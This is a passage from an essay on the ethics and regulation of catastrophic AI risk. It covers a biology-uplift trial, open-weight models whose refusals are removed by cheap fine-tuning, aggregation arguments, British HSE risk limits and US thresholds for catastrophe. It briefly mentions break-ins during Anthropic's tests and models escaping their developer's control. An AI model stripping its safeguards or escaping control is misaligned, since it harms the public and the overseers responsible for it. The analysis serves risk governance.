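*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public experiment on this question, a randomised trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience spent eight weeks attempting tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. Seventy-seven of them could use the internet and the leading AI models of the time, with the models' safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Four people with the models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five without them (6.6 per cent).

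The models may still have helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without the models and 40 per cent with them, but so few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks and generally got further before they failed. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

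The trial is weak evidence about current models, because Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 did not exist then and users have had another year to learn how to get good answers. It also left out some obstacles a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

Even for the models it tested, the trial measured the average effect on ordinary volunteers, but the danger of mass death comes mainly from a few unusually capable and determined people. If a model made one user in 10,000 dangerous, a group of 77 would have less than a 1 per cent chance of including such a user.

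### Models that nobody can recall

Hosted models run on the developer's computers, and users reach them over the internet. A developer can instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so anyone can download the model and run it privately. The computer scientist Stephen Casper, who has studied how AI might enable terrorism, told the Harvard Gazette that developers of hosted models can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for users who repeatedly ask about biological hazards. He thinks these safeguards are strong when developers use all of them.

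A user can remove an open-weight model's refusals by training it a little further, which Casper says costs a few thousand dollars at most. He counts about 15,000 altered models of this kind on Hugging Face and estimates that open models are about six months behind the best hosted ones.

If Anthropic discovers that Opus 5.5 is more dangerous than it thought, it can tighten the filters or withdraw the model, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't retrieve the copies. Suppose a model adds a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe each year. The total added risk is one in a million if the developer withdraws it after one year, but about thirty in a million if copies circulate for thirty years, unless better defences or newer models make the old one irrelevant.

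Under Frick's decomposition test, keeping a hosted model online is a new step each day, which the developer must justify by what it knows that day. But publishing weights is a single step, so the developer must justify all the later risk in advance, when it knows least. Open weights do let scientists adapt a model for their own work, and no company can cut them off from it. These advantages depend on the developer giving up control of the model. A hosted model also becomes as hard to recall as a published one if somebody steals its weights.

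### Eight thousand deaths or a small chance of eight billion

The damage from an infectious disease is highly correlated, because one infection leads to others. Two imaginary policies for the world's 8 billion people show the difference this makes. Under the independent policy, each person runs a separate one-in-a-million risk of death, while under the all-or-nothing policy there is a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies.

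| | Independent | All-or-nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that anyone dies | practically 100% | 1 in a million |
| Chance that everyone dies | practically zero | 1 in a million |

The independent policy will almost always kill between 7,700 and 8,300 people, while the all-or-nothing policy will almost certainly kill nobody. Real biological attacks would be somewhere in between, since most would probably fail or kill relatively few people, but the danger that worries developers most is closer to the all-or-nothing policy.

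Anyone who counts only expected deaths will be indifferent between the two policies. Ex ante contractualists will be too, because each person faces the same one-in-a-million risk of death under either policy and so has the same complaint.

Ex post contractualists don't have to be indifferent, because many of them discount a complaint by the chance that anyone will have it. Under the independent policy, somebody will almost certainly die, so that person's complaint keeps almost its full strength. Under the all-or-nothing policy, everyone has a complaint about death, but each complaint is discounted to a millionth of its strength. These contractualists will therefore prefer the all-or-nothing policy.

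This preference may seem reasonable at odds of one in a million, but it persists when the odds get much worse. If the chance that everyone dies is 50 per cent, each complaint about the all-or-nothing policy is still only half as strong as the strongest complaint about the independent policy. Someone who simply minimises the strongest individual complaint must therefore choose a 50 per cent chance of human extinction over 8,000 certain deaths.

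Limited aggregation avoids this result because half-strength complaints about death are serious enough to count, and 8 billion of them outweigh 8,000 full-strength ones. But it ignores complaints below some cut-off. If that cut-off is a thousandth of the strongest complaint, a chance of extinction just below one in a thousand counts for nothing against the 8,000 deaths, even though the expected number of deaths from it is almost 8 million.

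Ex ante contractualists do better here. If the chance of everyone dying exceeds one in a million, each person is safer under the independent policy and so has a reason to prefer it.

### Curran's ten patients

Curran (2022) argues in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* that anyone sceptical of adding up complaints will find it hard to justify efforts to prevent catastrophes. Her main target is longtermism, the view that we have compelling reasons to improve the prospects of people in the far future. In her example, a philanthropist called Arthur can either pay for treatment that will save ten patients from certain death or fund AI security research in a country of 100 million people. The country faces a one-in-a-million chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone in it. The research would halve that chance, which saves 50 lives in expectation.

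Ex ante, each patient stands to lose their life, while each of the 100 million stands to lose a one-in-two-million chance of survival. If we compare people one by one, the patients have the stronger complaints. Limited aggregation could favor the 100 million only if their tiny complaints were relevant to the patients' large ones. Curran proposes that a smaller complaint is relevant only if the person who has it could permissibly refuse to bear the smaller burden to save someone else from the larger one.

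She then imagines Harry, who sees a child choking on the other side of a road. If he crosses to help, he runs a very small risk of being killed by a car. Most people think he must cross anyway. Curran concludes that a tiny risk of death is irrelevant next to a large one, just as a headache is irrelevant next to a death.

Judging ex post helps the case for funding the research only if the risks are independent. Then Arthur can expect about 50 more people to die if he doesn't fund it, and he can tell the ten patients that he let them die to save more people. If the risks are correlated, he can't say this, because even without his donation it is almost certain that nobody will die. On the other side are 100 million complaints about death, each worth a two-millionth of a full one. Curran thinks it would disrespect the patients to add these up and weigh the total against their lives, so ex post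 sceptics about aggregation should choose the patients too.

One reply is that Curran discounts the complaints too early. If Arthur first imagined that the catastrophe would happen, he would see 100 million deaths on one side and ten on the other. Deaths are relevant when weighed against other deaths, so he could add them up and only then multiply the 100 million by the small probability of catastrophe, which gives 50 against ten. Curran considers a similar proposal, to decide which complaints are relevant before discounting them. She objects that it would prohibit air travel, because an undiscounted complaint about dying in a crash would make every passenger's convenience irrelevant. This is a fair objection to using the method everywhere, but it doesn't apply to Arthur's case, where there are deaths on both sides.

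A better reply is that Harry's duty to cross shows that one person must sometimes accept a tiny risk for somebody else, not that he may impose this risk on everyone. If crossing had the same small chance of killing the whole town, hardly anyone would tell him to cross, even though each of the townspeople might have had a duty to take that risk to save the child themselves.

Curran's reasoning has an alarming implication for the release of AI models. Suppose releasing a model without safeguards would save ten patients who would otherwise certainly die, but would create a one-in-a-million chance that everyone dies. The release would cause 8,000 expected deaths, yet Curran's reasoning favours it, because each patient's complaint against withholding the model is a million times as strong as anyone else's complaint against releasing it. Sceptics about aggregation could reply that endangering people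 is worse than failing to help them, but they would have to count it as a million times worse just to make the complaints equal.

Curran accepts that her argument may count against scepticism about aggregation, because the same reasoning would condemn much preparation for natural disasters. She doesn't claim that we should ignore catastrophes, and she suggests that no moral theory may be able to satisfy both intuitions consistently. The sceptics' view would let ten patients outweigh a danger to everyone alive, so it seems more sensible to give up some of the scepticism.

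### Extra weight for catastrophe

Many people have the opposite preference to the ex post contractualists and think the all-or-nothing policy is much worse. Catastrophe aversion is the view that a chance of one disaster is worse than separate accidents with the same expected number of deaths.

Part of this is easy to justify, because large disasters cause harms that separate deaths don't. A country can absorb 8,000 deaths, but if half its people die within a few months, hospitals close, food runs short and many of the survivors die too. If everyone dies, there are no later generations. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity is far smaller than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. People who simply add up harms can accept all of this if they count the further losses as well as the initial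 deaths.

Catastrophe aversion in the strict sense gives extra weight to the deaths themselves. One way to do this is to count n deaths as

n^a, with a greater than 1

and then multiply by the probability. If a is 1.1, the all-or-nothing policy is about four times as bad as the independent one, and as bad as about 28,000 certain deaths. If a is 2, it is as bad as 8 million certain deaths. There is no obvious way to choose the exponent, and small changes to it make an enormous difference.

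The main objection is that this can leave everybody worse off. Suppose the all-or-nothing policy has only a one in two million chance of killing everyone, so each person faces half the risk of death they face under the independent policy. Someone who uses an exponent of 1.1 will still choose the independent policy, doubling each person's risk and the expected number of deaths to avoid the chance of a single large disaster.

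A defender can answer that people care about more than their own survival. A mother might accept a higher risk of death if it meant that some of her children would almost certainly live. This is a good answer, but it again relies on something people lose when everyone dies together, so it doesn't show that each death counts for more in a large disaster than in a small one.

The caution Buchak recommends on other people's behalf doesn't clearly support catastrophe aversion either. Mogensen (2022) notes in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that some philosophers have claimed such caution makes preventing human extinction less desirable, because humanity's survival could itself turn out very badly.

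It therefore seems best to count the additional harms of a catastrophe separately, as far as possible, rather than apply a general multiplier. These harms are large enough to make the all-or-nothing policy clearly worse.

### Whether tiny probabilities should decide

If a catastrophe is bad enough, even a tiny chance of it can outweigh everything else in the calculation. Some people take this as a sign that the calculation has gone wrong. The philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the worry with a mugger who has forgotten his weapon, so he asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a vast reward later. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a chance Pascal gives of the mugger keeping his promise, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

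It is hard to find a principled place to stop, though. An even chance of three deaths seems worse than the certain death of one person, and a one-in-four chance of nine deaths seems worse again. After twenty such steps, each halving the probability and tripling the deaths, there is roughly a one-in-a-million chance of 3.5 billion deaths. If each prospect is worse than the one before, the last must be worse than the certain death of one person.

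Supporters of limited aggregation can accept every step and still reject the conclusion. They think complaints half as strong as the strongest are relevant, but complaints a millionth as strong are not. They must then say that each prospect is worse than the one before it while the first is worse than the last, so their ranking is circular. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas prove a general result of this kind in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. Any theory must either pursue tiny chances of enormous gains, pass up enormous gains to avoid tiny extra risks, or allow circular rankings.

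We can decide whether an AI should help with biological weapons without solving the paradox. A probability of one in a million is far higher than the probability that the mugger will keep his promise, and people have made biological weapons before. Ignoring small risks is no more defensible here than it was for chatbots.

The greater difficulty is that the estimate itself may be wrong. Suppose a developer's safety assessment puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. There is a one-in-a-hundred chance that the assessment contains a serious mistake, and if it does, the true risk is one in 10,000. The overall risk is then

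0.99 × (1 / 1,000,000,000) + 0.01 × (1 / 10,000)

or about one in a million, a thousand times the developer's figure. Almost all the danger comes from the possibility of a mistake. So independent checks on an assessment can matter more than further calculations based on the same assumptions.

People can also exaggerate the size of the harm. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that common calculations make preventing human extinction look far more valuable than it is, partly because they ignore background risk. If other dangers gave humanity a 10 per cent chance of extinction every century, it could expect to last only about nine more centuries after surviving this one. Preventing one attack would not then secure a future of millions of years, though the loss of 8 billion people would still be enormous.

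A tiny chance of preventing mass death can also count in favour of releasing a model. A model that helps scientists develop vaccines faster could make a natural pandemic less deadly. A developer that counts a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe should also count a two-in-a-million chance of preventing one, if it has equally good evidence for both.

### Medicines for the same people

A one-in-a-million chance of death takes 21 minutes of expected life from someone with forty years left. If a model leads to medicines that add an hour to everyone's expected life, each person has better prospects with the model than without it. Ex ante contractualists can then approve of releasing the model, because the same people get the benefit and bear the risk.

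But a developer can usually restrict a model instead of releasing all of it or none. Suppose that blocking the most dangerous requests gives up two of the sixty minutes and reduces the risk from 21 minutes to one. Each person then gains 39 minutes from the unrestricted model and 57 from the restricted one. Everyone can therefore reject the unrestricted release, even though it is better for them than no release. This comparison depends on how much medicine needs the dangerous part of the model's abilities. Casper thinks some of it does, because a model that can help with legitimate virology can probably help with harmful pathogens too.

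Safeguards can also be too strict. If a filter gave up half the medical benefit, each person would lose 30 minutes, more than they would lose from the whole risk it was supposed to remove. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August because they were catching too many harmless requests. The company kept blocking dual-use work, such as virology and toxicology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026), organisations whose biological research the safeguards impede can apply to a verification programme. If this works well, Anthropic can preserve most of the benefit for scientists without offering the same help to everyone.

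People also don't share the benefits and risks equally. New medicines tend to reach rich countries first, while a pandemic would spread everywhere and probably do the most damage where hospitals are weakest. Someone who will never be able to afford the medicines is more like Jeb, the farmer under the flight path, and the average gain of an hour doesn't answer their complaint. A developer could answer it better by helping to pay for vaccines and disease monitoring in the places that benefit least.

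### The attacker's guilt and the developer's share

A biological attack requires somebody who wants to kill people. Courts and moral philosophers have often held that someone who freely and deliberately commits murder is responsible for the death, while people who unknowingly helped are not. On this view, an attacker who tricks a model into helping is to blame for the attack, and the developer is at most one of many suppliers, like the publisher of a biology textbook.

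The attacker is guilty of murder, but this doesn't reduce the developer's responsibility by the same amount, because blame isn't a fixed quantity to be divided between them. If a guard leaves an armoury unlocked and a thief uses one of the guns to kill someone, the thief is fully responsible for the killing and the guard is fully responsible for leaving the door open. The guard would have been just as careless if no thief had come.

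To find the developer's contribution, we need to compare the danger with and without its model. Suppose N people would attempt an attack and a share s of them would get past the model's safeguards. Let q be each person's chance of success without the model and r the chance with its help. The model adds about

N × s × (r − q)

expected successful attacks. If 100 people try, a tenth of them get past the safeguards, and the model raises their chance of success from 1 to 1.4 in a million, it adds four in a million. Without safeguards it would add forty in a million. The developer didn't create the attackers' intentions, but it largely controls s, and it is answerable for leaving s higher than it needed to be. The formula leaves out anyone who would not have tried without the model.

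A potential victim has little reason to care whether a risk comes from an accident or an attacker, since either could kill her. Contractualists should therefore count the danger from foreseeable attackers among the burdens of permitting a model's release. A developer that has rated its own model as meaningfully helpful to novices can hardly claim that misuse was unforeseeable. This reasoning doesn't make every textbook publisher reckless, because a textbook usually adds little to what libraries already offer, and the publisher can't check who reads it, whereas the developer of a hosted model can refuse particular requests and verify particular users.

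Developers may also argue that holding back is pointless because a competitor will release something similar. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a chemist, George, who needs work and is offered a job at a laboratory researching chemical and biological warfare. If he refuses, a more zealous colleague will take the job. Williams thought George could still have good reason to refuse, because people have a special responsibility for what they themselves do. One company's restraint does make less difference when a competitor plans a similar release. But if open models are six months behind, holding back still allows six months to prepare defences, and a company that leaves out safeguards it could easily have added isn't excused because a competitor would have behaved worse.

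Someone other than the developer or the attacker often removes an open-weight model's refusals and publishes the altered version. That person shares the blame for an attack made with it, even if they only wanted a chatbot that never lectures its users. But 15,000 such models are already online, so a developer that publishes weights can expect somebody to remove its model's refusals. It should judge the release by what the model could do without them.

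## Numerical limits on acceptable risk

A developer with a good estimate of the danger from its model still has to decide how much danger to accept. Regulators of nuclear power, chemicals and aviation have faced this decision for decades and have set numerical limits for part of it. AI companies have mostly avoided setting such limits, although some laws now specify how large a disaster must be to count as catastrophic.

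### The British limits

The 1986 report of the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station, recommended that Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. HSE (1988) did so for nuclear power, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the approach to other industries.

The framework divides risks into three regions. A chance of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable for members of the public exposed to a risk "in the wider interest of society". A chance below one in a million a year is broadly acceptable. Risks in between are tolerable only if the operator has made them "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adopting every safety measure whose cost isn't grossly disproportionate to its benefit. For example, an operator can't refuse a filter that would prevent £1 million worth of harm merely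 because it costs £1.5 million.

HSE describes the top of this framework as based mainly on equity and the rest mainly on utility, which makes it a philosophical compromise. The upper limit protects each individual, much as contractualists would want, because large benefits to other people don't normally justify exceeding it. Below the limit, regulators weigh total costs against total benefits.

The limits also depend on the alternatives. HSE advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if residents would face more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of death a year, a tenth of the general limit. HSE sets this stricter limit because leaving a field empty costs little compared with altering a plant that already has neighbours.

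The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now oversees British nuclear sites, uses the same two numbers for the public. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2014) defines them as one person's chance of dying in a year and, for accidents, adds up the risk from every facility on a site. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) gives them "per plant-year", which a reader could take to mean the chance that a plant kills anybody in a year. If 100,000 neighbours each run an independent one-in-a-million annual risk, that chance is nearly 10 per cent.

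Aviation measures risk per flight-hour. Ziosi and colleagues cite an American standard under which failures that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. This is a design target, and actual crash rates are higher. AIN's *ICAO Flags Safety Risks as Traffic Sets Record* (2025) reports ten fatal accidents in more than 37 million commercial flights in 2024. If the average flight lasts two hours, that is one fatal accident in about 7.4 million flight-hours, or about 135 times the target rate. Pilots' mistakes and bad weather also cause accidents, so a strict limit on one source of danger doesn't guarantee an equally low total risk.

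### A point on the F-N curve

Regulators often show societal risk on an F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency (F) of accidents that kill at least a given number of people (N). Suppose a chemical works could have three kinds of accident:

| Accident | Deaths | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 10 | 1 in 1,000 a year |
| Explosion | 60 | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| Toxic cloud | 200 | 1 in 20,000 a year |

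To find the point on the curve for 50 deaths, we add the frequencies of the explosion and the toxic cloud, because both kill at least 50 people:

1/10,000 + 1/20,000 = 3/20,000

This is about 1 in 6,700 a year. HSE proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year, so the works passes. If engineers found another way for it to explode, equally likely and equally deadly, the frequency would rise to 1 in 4,000 and the works would fail.

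The societal limit can condemn a site that the individual limit permits. Imagine a plant in a city of a million people, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of releasing a cloud that kills 100 of them. If the wind is equally likely to carry the cloud over any district, each resident's risk is

1/1,000 × 100/1,000,000 = 1/10,000,000

Each resident's risk is therefore a tenth of what HSE regards as broadly acceptable. But accidents that kill at least 50 people are five times as frequent as the societal limit allows. The opposite can happen at a remote plant with a single farmhouse beside it. If the plant gives the farmer a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying each year, it breaks the individual limit, although it could never kill 50 people.

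The invented chatbot that led to about 620 deaths a year can pass both tests if risk is averaged over everyone. The average person's risk is only 1 in 13 million a year, and no single event kills 50 people. But if the victims are all relatives of users in crisis, each relative's risk is about 1 in 1,350 a year, more than seven times the individual limit. ONR measures risk to a hypothetical person in the most exposed position, which here would be a relative. HSE also admits that averages can mislead. It puts the risk of death from gas across Great Britain in the late 1990s at 1 in 1.5 million a year, but tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks faced a higher risk.

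The two limits don't have equal force in practice. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which concerns major chemical hazards, describes a policy of not forcing operators to reduce risks that are purely societal. A plant could therefore exceed the societal limit and face only a request for voluntary improvements. This seems hard to defend if the societal limit is meant to cover dangers that the individual limit doesn't.

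### Why companies measure capabilities

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung argued for similar limits on AI in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a given amount of harm may be. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that raises the yearly chance of a biological attack killing 1,000 people by more than 1 in 100,000. A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the company adds safeguards, such as Anthropic's CB-1 threshold for known chemical and biological weapons.

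Koessler and her co-authors think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds, because they concern the harm itself. But nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. They therefore recommend that companies first choose an acceptable level of risk, use it to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. This advice is sensible, and the first step matters most, because a company that skips it has no stated reason for setting a capability threshold at one level rather than another.

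Companies prefer capability thresholds because they can test a model's capabilities before release, but not how many people will try to misuse it. In the earlier formula for expected attacks, N × s × (r − q), a capability test mainly helps to estimate r, an attacker's chance of success with the model's help. If the number of would-be attackers, N, grows from 100 to 10,000, expected attacks increase a hundredfold while the model's test results stay the same. Ziosi and colleagues argue more generally that capability thresholds capture the possibility of harm but often neglect the circumstances that make it likely. In the break-ins during Anthropic's tests, for example, the danger came partly from an internet connection that nobody had checked.

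Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, looked for explicit limits in the safety policies of twelve AI companies, scoring each policy on 65 criteria adapted mainly from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. No company reached 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it is willing to accept. Many policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" but gave no way to measure them.

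These scores measure written commitments as they stood in 2025, so a careful company with a vague policy would score badly. The scoring also involves judgement, and some of the researchers had helped write the framework they scored against. But the finding on risk tolerance is easy to believe, because readers can check whether a policy contains a measurable limit. Stelling and colleagues add that a company without a stated limit still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, and outsiders can't easily tell when that level rises.

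### Marginal risk and the growing total

Many AI companies assess marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. This is reasonable, because a chatbot that only repeats what any library offers adds little danger.

The result depends on what the company compares its model with. Ziosi and colleagues list several baselines in use, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. The last two move. Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe starts at 1 in 10,000, and companies permit any release that raises the existing risk by no more than 10 per cent. After 25 such releases the risk is

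1/10,000 × 1.1^25 ≈ 1/920

or almost eleven times what it was, although every release followed the rule. Ziosi and colleagues call this the "boiling frog" problem. A fixed baseline, such as the risk in a particular year, would reveal the increase.

Comparing a model with competitors' models can also mislead when there are only two releases. Suppose two companies are each about to release a model that would create a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and releasing both would create no more risk than releasing one. Each company can take the other's release for granted and truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though together they create the 1 per cent risk. Parfit also included this kind of reasoning in his list of common mistakes in moral mathematics. He argued that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm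 people.

Limits on each company's total risk would also fail if nobody added the companies together. Suppose ten developers each accept a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe every year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

If the risks were fully correlated, the chance over ten years would be only about 1 per cent. Real risks are probably partly correlated, because developers use similar methods but different models and safeguards. However, most people who would accept a 0.1 per cent risk from one company haven't thereby agreed to 9.5 per cent from the industry.

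Even one developer's 0.1 per cent looks high by British standards. If the catastrophe killed everyone, each person's risk from that developer would be 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the individual limit. If it killed a million people chosen at random from the world's 8 billion, each person's risk would be only 1 in 8 million a year, well within the broadly acceptable region. But the annual chance of an accident killing at least 50 people would still be five times HSE's societal limit. An individual limit alone would therefore be poor protection against disasters that kill a small share of humanity. The comparison doesn't show that the developer would be breaking an established rule, because HSE intended its societal limit only for major industrial sites.

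Nuclear regulators deal with accumulation by adding up the risks on each site. According to ONR, a facility that only just meets its targets for accidents affecting people off the site gives a neighbour about a 1 in 100,000 risk of death a year. That is a tenth of the limit for the whole site, which leaves room for other facilities. Operators often divide the site's limit into quotas. A government could do the same for AI developers. To keep the chance of catastrophe over ten years below 1 per cent, ten developers could each have a quota of about 0.01 per cent a year, a tenth of what they accepted in the example. If ten more companies entered the market, every quota would have to halve. Established developers would object, but without a rule like this each new company would add to the public's risk.

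### As safe as flying

A limit could also be based on public opinion. Researchers at the University of Queensland surveyed 933 Australians in 2025 and found that 94 per cent expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) compares this expectation with forecasts that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2 and 12 per cent. It concludes that the risk from AI is at least 4,000 times higher than the risk of flying, and likens it to five Dreamliners crashing every day.

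The comparison is weaker than it looks because most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of an enormous disaster, so the result depends heavily on how many people that disaster would kill. Commercial aviation kills about 150 people a year by Noetel's count, so 4,000 times as many would be 600,000. A 2 per cent chance of killing everyone, spread over 75 years, amounts to about 2.1 million expected deaths a year, or 14,000 times as many as aviation. If the disaster killed a tenth of humanity, the multiple would be 1,400. Aviation deaths also vary a lot from year to year, and AIN gives 72 for 2023 and 296 for 2024.

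Noetel's other figure for flying, a 1 in 30 million risk of death, is for a single flight that the passenger chose to take. The forecasts concern something that could happen to everyone over three-quarters of a century, whether or not they use AI. Averaged over the world's population, 600,000 deaths a year would give each person an annual risk of about 1 in 13,000, slightly below the British limit for the public. The same estimate can therefore look outrageous compared with aviation and just about tolerable compared with a nuclear power station.

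When asked how safe AI systems should be, the 94 per cent may also have been thinking of a driverless car or a medical chatbot rather than a disaster that kills billions. Other questions in the survey were explicitly about catastrophe and are better evidence of people's views on it. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Half would refuse even a 1 per cent risk in return for solving climate change and living twenty years longer, which means about half did not rule out such a trade.

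These objections make the figure of 4,000 unreliable, but they don't show that AI's expected death toll is as low as aviation's. For that to be true, the forecasts would have to be too high by a factor of a thousand or more. Extinction forecasts are uncertain, but anyone who relies on an error that large should give reasons for expecting it.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

American laws mostly define catastrophe by the number of victims or the cost of the damage. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. It also restricts the term to certain kinds of incident, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model escaping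 its developer's control. New York's legislature first set the thresholds in its RAISE Act at 100 people or $1 billion, and later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

Anthropic used California's numbers in a draft federal bill that became public in October 2026. Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026) reports that the bill would let federal officials block a model only if it threatened an imminent catastrophe that nothing else could prevent. It would also stop states from enforcing stricter safety laws. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz called this an "absurdly high bar". Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the wording came from California law, that companies would remain liable for harm, and that it may be time to reconsider the thresholds.

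Cimino's first point is a weak defence, because the same definition serves different purposes in the two texts. In California, it mainly determines which dangers a company must describe and plan for. In the draft bill, it would also determine when the government may intervene. A fairly high cut-off is reasonable for disclosure and planning requirements, since other laws still cover smaller accidents, but it is much less reasonable as a condition for stopping a model that is about to kill 40 people.

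HSE's societal limit also uses fifty deaths, but pairs that number with a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year. The American definition requires only a "foreseeable and material risk". It specifies how many people must be in danger but not how probable the danger must be, so a company and a regulator could disagree about whether a one-in-a-million chance is material.

The requirement of a single incident leaves out harms that happen one at a time. A chatbot that contributed to 620 separate killings a year would never meet the threshold. An attack with 35 victims, like the one in Tumbler Ridge, would also fall below it, even if a court found that ChatGPT had materially contributed to the attack and every injury was serious. The cut-off also treats 51 deaths and 8 billion deaths the same, though it would be strange to demand the same precautions against both. Theft of private data may ruin many lives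 without damaging any property.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, does not set a limit based on the number of deaths. Signatories must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This list covers some harms that the American limits leave out, such as large-scale manipulation that injures nobody. But each company defines its own acceptable level of risk, so two companies could comply while accepting very different levels.

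### Who sets the limit

Expertise can help estimate a risk, but it can't settle whether other people should have to live with it. The *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues*, from the chemical engineers' professional body IChemE, observes that one group may get the benefits of an industry while another faces the harm. It explains that this is why, in Britain, Parliament defines the public's attitude to major industrial hazards, with advice from experts and the people affected.

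HSE's societal limit has this kind of origin. Experts studied the risk from industrial plants on Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, and Parliament discussed their reports. Ministers judged the risk just tolerable after improvements to the plants, and HSE later based its figure of 1 in 5,000 on that judgement. No calculation showed that 1 in 5,000 was morally correct, and different ministers might have chosen another number, but the people who chose it answered to voters and didn't own the plants.

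Such limits can be revised. A government taskforce recently called for a review of Britain's nuclear guidance, and ONR consulted the public on a new edition in the summer of 2026. The draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), keeps both numbers but renames the lower one the "regulatory focus level", below which inspectors should not press for further improvements. ONR also expects operators to have their own measures of risk, which inspectors can compare with ONR's. AI companies' safety policies usually lack this outside comparison, because the company both chooses the threshold and decides whether its model has crossed it.

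Koessler and her co-authors also think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds for AI. Regulators can add up the risks from competing companies, which no single company has the authority or information to do. They can also protect a minority that bears most of the danger, provided they set an individual limit as well as a societal one. Regulators can use surveys to inform these decisions, but a majority that expects to benefit may be too willing to accept a risk that falls mainly on other people.

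However, the danger may reach people outside a national regulator's jurisdiction. Under ONR's 2014 principles, the count of eventual deaths from a severe nuclear accident includes only people in the United Kingdom. A similar rule for American AI developers would leave out about 96 per cent of humanity. Congress has no mandate to accept a risk of death on behalf of Australians, but it doesn't need their permission to forbid American companies to impose that risk. Foreigners might lose some benefits as a result, such as new medicines, and their governments could reasonably ask for a say in that too. Until countries agree on a shared limit, each can at least count foreign deaths in full when it decides what its developers may do.

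## Superintelligence: risking everyone's life for everyone's benefit

A superintelligence would be an AI system far more capable than people at practically every intellectual task. None exists yet, but several companies are trying to build one, and some of the people involved think it could kill everyone. Many estimates of this risk are above one in a hundred, and some are above one in ten, whereas in most of the other cases the risk to any one person was tiny. But the possible benefits are also much larger, since a superintelligence might cure most diseases. The people who bear the risk could share in these benefits.

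### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published the prospectus for its first public sale of shares. Companies normally use part of a prospectus to warn investors about risks such as competition and regulation, and Anthropic's warnings took up about 90 pages. *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports the company's statement that people inside and outside it worry that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. Anthropic conceded that its safeguards are incomplete and that people have got round them. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the company also wrote that its models' capabilities might advance faster than its safety measures. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) adds its warning that the entire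 insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

Companies have a legal incentive to list every danger they can think of, so these warnings are weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the company plays the danger down by mentioning existential risk only briefly and trying to sound like a normal business. Even so, the warnings mean that Anthropic can't later claim it never considered a catastrophe possible.

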